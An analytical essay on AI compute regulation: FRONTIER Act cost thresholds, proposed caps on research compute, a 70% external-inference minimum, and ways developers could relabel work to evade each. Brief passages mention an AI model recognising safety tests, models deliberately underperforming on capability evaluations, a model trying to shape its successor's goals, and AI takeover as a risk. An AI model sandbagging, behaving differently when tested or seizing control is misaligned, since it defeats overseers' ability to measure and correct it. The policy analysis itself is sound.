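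Suppose that a cluster, a large group of connected chips, costs $2 billion over the 36 months. Research uses 50% of the available chip-hours and customers use 40%. The remaining 10% stay idle so that the company can handle sudden surges in demand. There are several reasonable ways to calculate the cost of research:

| Method | Research share | Cost counted as development |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all chip-hours, with idle time assigned to customers | 50% | $1.00 billion |
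| Share of the chip-hours in use | 56% | $1.11 billion |
| Share of FLOP, if research uses the chips twice as intensively | 71% | $1.43 billion |

The last row assumes that research work uses 40% of each chip's arithmetic capacity and customer requests use only 20%. Research then performs 50 × 0.4 = 20 units of arithmetic and serving performs 40 × 0.2 = 8, so research accounts for 20 of the 28 units, or 71%. The company could report every chip-hour accurately under any of these methods, but its qualifying expenditures would vary by $430 million depending on which one it chose.

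AI companies disclose little about how they currently divide their compute costs. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has explained its method, so Tom's Hardware could only put an upper limit on what Anthropic spends on serving paying customers.

Compute used to serve free users can also be hard to classify. A company could count it as a cost of providing the service or as marketing, since some of those users will later pay, and the FRONTIER Act treats neither as development. But if the company also uses free users to compare two versions of an unfinished model, the same requests both serve the public and evaluate the model. The bill deals with a similar overlap in its definition of a model's release by looking at the "primary purpose" of giving outsiders access, but it has no such test for spending.

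Companies also have a reason to put costs under research. Investors look at gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For example, a developer with $8 billion in revenue and $5 billion in serving costs has a gross margin of 37.5%. If it moves $0.5 billion of shared costs from research to serving, the margin falls to about 31%. The lower margin would discourage the move if the company had to divide costs the same way in its accounts and for the FRONTIER Act. The bill doesn't require that, so the company could divide them differently for investors and the government.

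Another House bill would give developers less choice over how they price their computing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Using cloud prices would stop a developer from lowering its total by assigning a low cost to the chips it owns, but the developer would still decide how many chip-hours to record as training.

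### Who could gain from moving costs

The developer with the 37.5% margin has $15.4 billion in total costs over the 36 months. It spends $3.4 billion on researchers, data and other clear development costs, and $12 billion on shared clusters. It first assigns $7 billion of the cluster costs to research, then changes its method and assigns $6.5 billion.

| Costs over 36 months | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
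| Clearly development | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Shared clusters: research | $7.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| **Development spending under the bill** | **$10.4 billion** | **$9.9 billion** |
| Shared clusters: serving customers | $5.0 billion | $5.5 billion |

Research's share of the clusters has fallen from 58% to 54%, which is less than the difference between two of the methods above. The developer has left the top tier without changing how it uses any of its chips. It still needs a safety framework and a yearly audit, but it no longer needs a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

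The government might not notice how a company had divided its shared costs. A large developer's registration statement would list its owners, addresses and contacts, but not its development spending. The yearly audit would cover the safety framework, not the calculation that put the company in its tier. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write regulations on several subjects, but not on how to divide shared costs. If the Attorney General investigated and a court rejected the company's method, the penalty for failing to hire the licensed organisation could reach $1 million a day. However, the company would have a fair defence, because the bill doesn't specify a method.

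The largest developers spend too much to get below the threshold by reclassifying expenditures. Anthropic spent just over $10 billion on research compute, including internal use, in the 18 months to June 2026. That figure excludes salaries and covers only half the period that the bill considers. If spending in the second half of 2026 matched the first, the two-year total would be about $16 billion. Anthropic would have to reclassify nearly $6 billion, or more than a third of its research compute, to get below the threshold on compute alone. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and its stock of chips is far larger now. A developer with $40 billion in qualifying expenditures would have to reclassify more than three quarters of them, which no plausible change of method could justify.

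For a fast-growing developer near the line, moving costs mostly buys time. If its 36-month total doubles every year and it leaves out a fraction *f* of its qualifying expenditures, it delays the date on which it crosses the threshold by

delay in years = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

Moving $0.5 billion out of $10.4 billion makes *f* about 4.8%, which gives a delay of 26 days. Even leaving out 20% would delay the duties by only about four months. A developer whose spending has levelled off near $10 billion could stay below the threshold indefinitely. The Commerce Department could not lower the threshold to cover that developer, even if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to develop, because the bill allows the department only to raise the thresholds.

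The same applies to smaller developers near the $1 billion line. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025. At that pace, a company would spend about $1.1 billion in 36 months, and could get below the line by moving 10% of that spending. Getting below the line would matter only if the company had also trained a model above the FLOP threshold and earned more than $50 million.

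The revenue test lets a developer avoid the top tier without relying on accounting. A developer that spent $25 billion on research over three years but earned only $4 billion would not be in the top tier. If it earned $40 million, it would have only the duties of the lowest tier. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to give up most of their business to get under the revenue threshold, so they have no reason to try. But a laboratory with patient investors could keep its best models to itself and use them mainly to automate its own research, the kind of work that worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". The trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested has no revenue test and would cover that laboratory as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

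## A cap on total research compute, and how workloads could be moved out of it

The thresholds in the EU, the US states and the FRONTIER Act determine which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how much compute those developers can use for research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), the blogger Felipe Calero proposed limiting the research itself. Calero isn't sure that slowing down will ever be a good idea, but thinks governments should have a workable method ready in case it is.

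### A cap, a tax and a limit on single runs

Calero would set a yearly cap on each company's research compute. As a company approached the cap, it would pay an increasing tax rate on each additional unit. The tax would start only above a certain amount, so small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap would limit the compute in any single training run.

The overall cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as an AI system that its developer can't control. The tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. It also lets the most valuable research continue, because companies would first drop the experiments that weren't worth the extra cost. But the tax would slow companies less as research became more profitable. The limit on single runs stops a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one model.

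Regulators could raise the cap over time. They could also raise it for a company with an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company can manage the risks of faster progress. This would reward safety work and avoid a problem with the exemption that Casper and colleagues proposed, which requires someone to decide which experiments are safety research.

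Calero would measure research in FLOP, including failed runs, because he thinks spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate. Counting FLOP would avoid arguments over chip prices and idle time, but it would favour work that uses chips less intensively. If generating text uses 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and training uses 40%, the same FLOP allowance allows twice as many chip-hours of text generation.

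### Why he would count all research

Limiting only final training runs, which are few and large, would be easier. Calero objects that these runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and that most improvements in training methods come from the rest. Better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of FLOP. If they made each FLOP three times as effective every year, then after two years a run at an unchanged limit would match one that used nine times as much compute with the original methods.

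*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model that supports Calero's choice. In it, the length of tasks AI can complete depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that themselves need compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks. The assumption about experiments is contestable because it rules out a runaway process in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips. If that process is possible, a cap on research compute would slow progress less than the model predicts.

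Calero cautions that the figure of one tenth rests on very few companies and that the ratio may change. He also argues that large runs contribute to research, since some methods only work on large models. He doubts that anyone could have discovered today's reasoning methods with a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, however many experiments they ran. A limit on single runs would therefore slow the search for better methods too.

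He also points out that a cap on each company holds back only the leaders. Their competitors could catch up, partly by using ideas the leaders publish, and more companies would then have dangerous models. Preventing this might require a cap on the whole field.

### What would count as research

Calero concedes that a cap on all research compute is harder to enforce than a cap on single runs, because research consists of many separate jobs. He adds that some jobs are hard to classify, such as generating synthetic data or using a model internally for something like finance. He would count any computing that the company controls and whose outputs benefit research "in some way". This includes spending on APIs, which let a company send requests to models running on someone else's chips.

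This rule counts compute used for research, whether the chips are doing training or inference. Generating rollouts and synthetic data counts because developers use both to train the model. Running a coding agent that speeds up the training software counts too. If the same agent spends half its time on the billing system, the regulator has to decide how much of its compute to include.

The phrase "in some way" could cover almost anything. A finance agent that finds a cheaper electricity contract frees money for experiments. If a developer trains its next model on customer conversations, the answers it gave those customers also benefit research, so external inference might count toward the cap. A regulator would probably have to narrow the rule, for example to outputs used directly in training or experiments. Developers would then have a reason to keep as much work as possible just outside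 the new definition.

Calero also suggests roughly checking the research compute a company reports by comparing it with the company's total compute minus its inference compute. For the hypothetical developer with 100 units, 40 of which serve customers, this gives the correct figure of 60.

The check gives the wrong result if the figures for total compute and inference cover different chips, which can happen when cloud companies serve a developer's models. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Suppose a cloud company uses another 15 units to serve the hypothetical developer's models. If the developer counts them in its inference but not in its total, the check gives 100 − 55 = 45 units of research, which is 15 too few. The regulator would have to count the cloud company's chips in both figures or in neither.

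### Recording research as inference

Calero acknowledges that a dishonest company could defeat the check by recording research as "inference". He doesn't explain how, but reinforcement learning offers an easy way to do it.

Suppose a developer has its model attempt each of a large set of maths problems ten times. The chips that generate these attempts may be in the same cluster that serves customers, running the same software. The developer then uses other chips to train the model on the best attempt at each problem. If the company classifies work by what the chips are doing, only this last step counts as training.

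Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten rollouts of equal length and trains on only one, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token in the rollout it keeps, and training takes 6. About 77% of the compute would appear in the records as inference. If the developer trained on all ten, training would take 60 FLOP instead of 6, and the inference share would fall to 25%. The same arithmetic applies to synthetic data, which developers also generate in bulk and then filter.

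Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of growing inference compute depend heavily on whether it serves outside users or is used for training inside the lab. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained its o3 model using many runs of an earlier model, o1. A regulator who saw o1 generating text would have needed to know where the text went to tell whether it was for customers or for training o3.

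A developer could also describe research agents as ordinary internal use. Calero mentions that internal use is hard to classify, but this workaround is inferred from what the agents do. A company might give every employee a coding assistant and pay for all of them from a general office budget. Some of these assistants would then run overnight, reading experimental results and writing code for the next experiments. The records would accurately show a coding assistant writing code, but not that the code was for research.

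Relabelling agents would hide only part of the work, because the experiments they launched would still run on research chips and count toward the cap. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by 2027 the leading company would use 35% of its compute for large experiments, 20% to generate synthetic data and only 5% to 10% to run AI research agents. If that is roughly right, a developer could hide more compute by relabelling synthetic data generation than by relabelling agents.

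### Using other companies

Calero also expects companies to split themselves up. Splitting is more useful under a cap than under a threshold, because each new company gets its own allowance. With a cap of 30 units per company, a developer that needed 60 for research could split into two companies and still use all 60. The tax creates a similar incentive. If it started at 20 units, one company using 30 would owe tax on 10 of them, while two companies using 15 each would owe nothing.

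Calero says regulators would need to prevent this or add up the compute of related companies. The FRONTIER Act's affiliate clause is meant to do something similar, but such clauses depend on who controls whom, so two laboratories with different owners could still agree to run different experiments and exchange the results. They would have to trust each other with their best ideas, which is a serious obstacle because the leading companies compete fiercely.

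Buying research from a contractor may be easier. If a developer rents chips or pays to use another company's model, Calero's rule should include that compute. But if a contractor runs experiments on its own chips and sells the developer a finished dataset or a tested training method, the rule, on a plain reading, doesn't apply, because the developer never controlled the chips.

Contractors could find plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta, which also develop AI, had a large part of the rest. A regulator could count the compute behind anything a contractor made to order. A dataset sold to several developers would be harder to deal with, since counting all the compute toward each of them would exaggerate the total.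 Developers also have a reason to limit what they buy from contractors, who can't do much useful work on a secret training method without learning about it.

### A cap of 30 units

The 100-unit developer uses 60 units for research: 6 for final training runs, 44 for experiments and 10 for internal use that is hard to classify. Suppose the government caps the developer's research compute at 30 units. If all 60 units count toward the cap, the developer has to cut its research compute in half.

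If the developer persuades the regulator that the 10 unclear units are office work, it has only 50 units of declared research and needs to cut 20, leaving 30. It can then also use the 10 unclear units for research, for a total of 40. In the table below, the developer finds customers for all the compute it can no longer use for research.

| Units | All research declared | 10 units declared as office work |
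|---|---|---|
| External inference | 70 | 60 |
| Declared research | 30 | 30 |
| Declared office work | 0 | 10 |
| **Actual research** | **30** | **40** |
| Total minus all inference | 30 | 30 |
| Total minus external inference | 30 | 40 |

Calero's check doesn't detect the extra research if the regulator subtracts all inference, because office work with AI models is inference too. Subtracting only external inference would reveal a difference of 10 units, and the developer would have to prove that those units weren't research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a minimum for external inference as one of its options.

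If the developer also recorded 10 units of compute for rollouts and synthetic data as inference, it could use 50 units for research, only 10 fewer than before the cap.

The tax gives companies below the cap a reason to relabel research too. Suppose the tax on each additional unit rises steadily from nothing at 20 units to the full cost of the unit at 30. A developer using 30 units pays tax equal to the cost of 5 units. If it relabels 2 units, the tax falls to the cost of 3.2 units. This saves 36% of the tax by moving only a fifth of the taxed compute, because the last units are taxed at the highest rates.

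### Company records and large training runs

Calero thinks enforcement is manageable partly because AI companies already have to track their compute carefully. Chips are scarce and expensive, so managers need to know which teams are using them. A regulator could use the same records, and a company that kept a false set for the government would risk being exposed by its own employees.

Records from before the cap would be especially useful, because companies had little reason then to disguise research as office work. If a type of job appeared under research in 2026 and under office work in 2028, an inspector could ask what had changed. Anthropic has already told investors that it includes internal use under research and development, so it would have to explain itself if it told the regulator something different.

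But even a log that shows exactly which agent ran, for how long and on which chips may not show whether its work on a shared piece of software was research. The company could report every chip-hour truthfully and still stay under the cap by classifying that work as something other than research.

Calero's other protection is the limit on single training runs. He argues that even if a company hid some research, it would struggle to disguise a large training run. Such a run occupies a very large group of closely connected chips for weeks or months, and the traffic between them differs from a chatbot's. Reinforcement learning is easier to disguise, because separate groups of chips can generate the rollouts and much of the work is inference.

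Even a perfect limit on large runs would cover only a small part of the research compute. In the 100-unit example, final runs take 6 of the 60 research units. The other 54 go to smaller jobs, which are the easiest for a developer to relabel. The limit would stop the developer from using all 30 permitted units on one model, which would be five times what its final runs used before, but it would not reveal 10 units of hidden experiments.

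Hidden experiments help a developer mainly if it can use the results in a large run, and that run would still have to stay within the limit. The limit therefore gives some protection against a sudden jump in scale. But if the experiments doubled training efficiency, a 6-unit run would produce a model that previously needed 12 units.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long text-predicting phase of training) for its next model, while letting its other research continue. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it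 isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic also gave up some research effort by moving dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News, 2026).

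Outsiders can't easily check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original plan and the delay. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks earlier in the year, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

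The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of Anthropic's decision. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but Anthropic would still make up more than 90% of the lost time.

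The main reason is probably that Anthropic could keep looking for better training methods between November and January and use them when pretraining began. The later run would then produce a better model than the earlier one would have with the same compute. The company could also use the pretraining chips in the meantime for experiments or for more reinforcement learning on its existing models.

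Calero describes the same effect in his criticism of temporary pauses on training. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so when it ends, companies can train a much better model for the same money. Progress is then unusually fast for a while and makes up much of the lost time. He calls the accumulated potential an "overhang".

A rough calculation also suggests a small effect. Suppose final runs take a tenth of research compute, every unit of compute contributes equally to progress, and the chips for the final run sit idle for six weeks. The company then loses a tenth of 42 days' research, or about four days. It loses less if it uses the idle chips for other research. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, so the similar result may be partly a coincidence.

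The delay could matter more if Anthropic needed the new model to make its next discoveries. Calero's point about methods that only work at large scale is a reason to think so. The six-week delay may also affect competition between companies more than it affects when dangerous capabilities arrive, because a company can lose much of its lead without the whole field slowing down. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

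Anthropic is also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout "takeoff" would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Takeoff is the period of very fast progress as AI takes over AI research. These estimates assume that the company applies the rule repeatedly, whereas the six-week pretraining delay happened once, so they don't show that the 14-day wait is better. But the wait does slow research directly, by temporarily keeping the company's most capable model out of the work.

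It creates another boundary for a developer to exploit, because the new model may still do safety research during those 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. A better way to train a model to follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more useful.

Lifland favours caps on research compute, while Amodei would prefer the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under Amodei's approach, regulators would not have to classify compute, but they would need reliable tests of what a model can do. Such tests are getting harder to trust. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a safety test.

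## The proposal to reserve 70% of compute for outside customers

To enforce Calero's cap, a regulator would have to find all of a developer's research. In early August 2026, about a week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the AI Futures Project suggested counting the work for customers instead. Each frontier AI company would have to use at least a fixed share of its compute, for example 70%, for external inference. Another share, for example 25%, would go to safety research that the company publishes. Only the remaining 5% could go to making its models more capable.

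For the hypothetical developer with 100 units, this would be a drastic change:

| Use | Now | 70% minimum for customers | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Everything else | 60 | 30 | 5 |

The developer now uses 6 units just for final training runs. Under the full split, it would not have enough compute to repeat those runs, let alone the experiments that led to them.

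The group worked on its ideas for most of a week and calls them tentative. The split is one of four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by setting the minimum for customers at 100%. A company would then have to use its chips to serve customers or leave the chips idle. It could not train frontier models. Its engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and it might stockpile training data for later. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume. That rule could be the 70/25/5 split, or it could let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The last option, which the group thought best in principle, would limit how much risk a company may create.

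### Who has to prove what

The AI Futures Project gives practical reasons for regulating shares of compute. Companies would keep earning money while their research shrinks. The shares are numbers that an auditor can check, and they apply to every frontier company alike, so officials would find it hard to use them against a company they dislike. Bribery would also be easier to expose, because whether a company reached 70% is less a matter of opinion than whether its research was too risky.

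The group doesn't discuss whether a minimum is harder to game than a cap, but it probably is, because it shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Under a cap, a developer gains whenever a job isn't counted as research, and the regulator has to show that it should be. To meet a minimum, the developer has to show that enough of its compute went to external inference. Compute used by a coding agent that ran overnight for no clear purpose, or by a job missing from the logs, doesn't count toward the 70%. The regulator can therefore check only the jobs claimed as external inference, without classifying everything else the company runs.

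In the 100-unit example, the developer got around a 30-unit cap and did 40 units of research by passing off 10 of them as office work. A 70% minimum for outside customers leaves 30 units for research and ambiguous work together. The developer would gain nothing by relabeling internal work, because the total stays at 30 whether it calls the work research or payroll. It could still cheat over who counts as a customer or hide chips from the total.

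Work for outsiders also leaves better evidence than internal work. It creates internet traffic, and a paying customer usually has an invoice in its own accounts. A developer would need another company's help to fake all this, but could relabel an internal job by editing a database. Invoices also limit how much compute the developer can plausibly claim to have used for customers. Suppose a customer pays for a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, the work takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 280 hours on one H100 at 20% utilisation. An auditor would question a claim of 2,000 hours. Free users create traffic but have no invoices, so claims about them are harder to check.

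The drawback is that the minimum does not distinguish research from other internal uses. Real office work, tests for dangerous abilities and spare chips for busy periods all compete with research for the same 30 units. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, gives an example of a company with 7% of its compute idle. Under the 70/25/5 split, those idle chips alone would exceed the 5% left for everything else, so the company would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. A workable law would have to measure shares of the compute in use, or allow for some spare capacity.

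### Research that depends on sales

If a developer has total compute *C* and the minimum share for customers is *f*, then

everything else ≤ (1 − *f*) × *C*

The rule can also start from *E*, the compute that customers actually use:

everything else ≤ *E* × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

With a 70% minimum, the developer needs 2⅓ units of customer work for every unit of other work. Under the full split, it needs 14 units of customer work for every unit of capabilities research.

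A laboratory that kept its best models to itself could therefore do no research at all. The FRONTIER Act's revenue tests, by contrast, would excuse that laboratory from the heavier duties. But the minimum would also block research at a start-up that had not yet released its first model, so it would need a coverage threshold or a grace period. The AI Futures Project would apply the minimum only to frontier companies.

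Established developers would have to find many more customers. At most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending went to external inference in the first half of 2026, so it would have to more than double that share. The company says demand exceeded its supply, which suggests it could find some of these customers. But if every leading developer moved to 70% at once, the price of inference would probably fall. That would please customers but might displease investors who had paid for the chips in the hope of better models.

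If the developer can't find enough outside customers, research shrinks further. Suppose the 100-unit developer can find customers for only 56 units. If idle chips don't count in the total, it can use at most 24 units for everything else and must leave 20 idle.

### A fixed share of a growing total

A 70% minimum permits 30 units of other work when the developer has 100 units. When it has 200, the minimum permits 60, which is as much as the developer used for research and internal work before the rule existed. To hold the amount constant while total compute grows by a factor of *g*, the regulator would have to raise the minimum to

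new minimum = 1 − (1 − *f*) ÷ *g*

| Total compute | Left over at a 70% minimum | Minimum that would keep it at 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 30 units | 70% |
| 200 units | 60 units | 85% |
| 400 units | 120 units | 92.5% |
| 1,700 units | 510 units | 98.2% |

The last row is plausible, since OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. At that pace, a developer that had to halve its research compute would regain the old level within six months. If the full split cut its research compute from 60 units to 5, recovery would take about 21 months. Growth might be slower, particularly if the developer had to find customers for 70% of every new data centre.

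Reserving a constant share of compute for outside customers reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. If the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is right, progress would fall behind and then return to roughly its old speed.

A higher minimum is also harder to enforce accurately. If an auditor of the 100-unit company wrongly counts 1% of its compute as external inference, the company gets 31 units for other work instead of 30. If the company has 1,700 units and the minimum is 98.2%, the same 1% error gives it 47 units, over 50% more than the intended 30.

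The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure what the newest models can do, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums, and so the compute left for research, if progress is too fast or too slow. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, with some private tests added to make it harder to manipulate. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by briefly training a model on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

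### Safety research that rivals can read

A minimum for safety research has the same problem as the exemption that Casper and colleagues proposed, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could do this well, since companies know far more about their own work. Instead, it would have auditors check whether the company had published the work. The company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic.

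Publication is supposed to discourage companies from using the safety share for capabilities research. If a company spends $100 million of that compute finding a better way to train models, its competitors get the method for free. If it wants an advantage over them, it will do such work with its private 5%.

This deterrent is probably weaker than it sounds. The company has to spend the 25% on published work anyway, so it saves no compute by avoiding capabilities research. If it does capabilities research there, it gives up some safety research but gets a better model, though its rivals get one too. A company might accept that if it wants customers to buy more AI in general, or if it has more chips than its rivals for using a new method. The requirement would hardly deter a developer that already publishes its methods. Publication would still let outsiders see what the company was doing, which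 should expose the most blatant abuses.

Strict publication could also make the safety research less useful. To study whether a company's newest model behaves well, researchers need access to the model and its training code. If they must publish everything, managers may deny them that access. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that companies could use all of it on capabilities without doing great harm. Companies would publish the results and code of every job by default. They could hold back code in categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that the company didn't use redactions to keep capabilities gains to itself.

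Once these rules seemed to be producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the minimum for safety, perhaps to 25%. During the trial, a company that had to reserve 70% of its compute for customers and 5% for safety would have 25% left, compared with 5% under the full split.

The group thinks another version would be nearly as good. Companies would keep the research private, and auditors would verify that it was about safety and estimate how much each company gained from any insights into capabilities. The government would adjust the minimum to allow for those gains. This would protect trade secrets but require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

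### How much time the split would buy

The group estimated the effect of the full split using the latest version of its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones ranging from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. The August estimates start the split at the coding milestone, called Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI.

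The calculation counts 10% of compute as going to capabilities research. Half of that is the 5% allotted to it, and the other half is the fifth of safety compute that is assumed to produce capabilities gains. A 90% minimum for customers, with no separate minimum for safety, would leave the same 10%. The group compared the results with full-speed progress under the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It found that a constant share adds most of its extra time while AI is still at relatively low levels of capability. By contrast, under the rule against doing research with models less than nine months old, progress is faster at first and slower later.

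In the August baseline, the group's median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the group had moved to shorter timelines by November, after new findings from the evaluator METR. If the milestone is closer, a government that waits for it has less time to prepare.

In a newer, rough estimate for a similar policy, Larsen and Dean calculate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", another name for takeoff, by about a year. Amodei favours a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used for capabilities research, which would cause a shorter delay. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that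 the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

A simple calculation makes the one-year figure look reasonable. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the limit. Cutting this share to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about 4.1-fold a year, and a company growing that fast would regain its old amount of research compute in a little over a year. This doesn't confirm the estimate, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which matters a great deal in the group's own model.

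Some evidence also suggests that less compute might slow research by less than this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. He estimated how much compute each one took to develop and how powerful the hardware was, then asked which of them a limit on compute would have prevented. He concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow innovation much. The compute needed for the most compute-intensive kinds of innovation roughly doubled each year, but OpenAI's capacity has grown faster. Under a constant share, a developer growing as fast as OpenAI could run more of these projects every year. However, the study covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning may need more compute for each discovery.

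### Time early or time late

The AI Futures Project itself objects that a constant share adds time at the wrong stage. As an invented example, suppose that at full speed, AI takes 12 months to progress from automating coding to automating all AI research, and another 3 months to become superintelligent. If a compute rule makes both stages three times as long, they take 36 and 9 months. Of the 30 extra months, 24 come in the first stage.

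The group would rather have more of that time in the second stage, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI could do more useful work on alignment and on how to govern itself. A minimum that rose as models improved would help, but somebody would have to choose the right times to raise it.

In August, the group therefore preferred to regulate risk directly. Several independent assessors, each with an employee's access, would estimate the chance that a company's activities in the coming period would lead to disaster. The government would combine their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum level of risk. This would reward precautions that a compute rule would not. For example, if a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, it could lower its assessed risk by taking the model out of use. It could also choose a safer but less efficient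 design, or spend more on monitoring its AI agents.

The group's example of a limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. The group assumes that rushing from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Good regulation might reduce this to 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 42% after 18 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6%. The group admits even a 40% risk would be enormous. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

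Nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk nearly as accurately as chip-hours. Companies would press the assessors to accept low estimates, and a hostile government could press them to give a particular company a high one. An assessor who looks only at the coming month may also undervalue research that will make AI safer years later. A compute share is a cruder measure of danger, but it leaves less room to dispute whether a company has complied.

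thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, reached a similar view to the group's. He was most interested in requiring safety cases, despite the difficulty, and liked the idea of a minimum for safety research as an addition. He left the percentages open and saw obvious problems in defining what would count.

### The Institute for Progress's version

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) set out the Institute for Progress's version on August 6. This version would not impose any shares in advance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, would write guidelines that set the risk threshold, with advice from AI companies, chip makers and independent testers. If the threshold were crossed, the government would consider incentives to move resources, but none would move automatically. The resources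 could go to serving customers, safety research, or work that helps society withstand attacks or accidents.

IFP does not think that current automation justifies such a step. It wants government and industry to plan for a sudden acceleration, even if they don't follow the plan exactly. The guidelines would cover researchers as well as chips and include ways to keep the companies commercially viable. A minimum for customers would not restrict researchers, who could look for methods that need less compute.

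The 70% minimum does well on one of IFP's criteria for a good policy and badly on another. It makes more compute available to customers, which helps meet the criterion that a policy should speed up the spread of existing AI, or at least slow it as little as possible. But IFP also says a policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. Under the minimum, an AI company's medicine-design team would compete for compute with its team automating AI research, though IFP wants to encourage applications like medicine design.

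IFP has to say which activities are dangerous in order to treat the two teams differently. Its version therefore burdens harmless research less, but is easier to evade. If a company could earn a tax credit by reducing "automated AI research", it might move its coding agents into an "applications" division and let them continue much as before. Like Calero's cap, the guidelines would need a detailed definition and somebody to enforce it.

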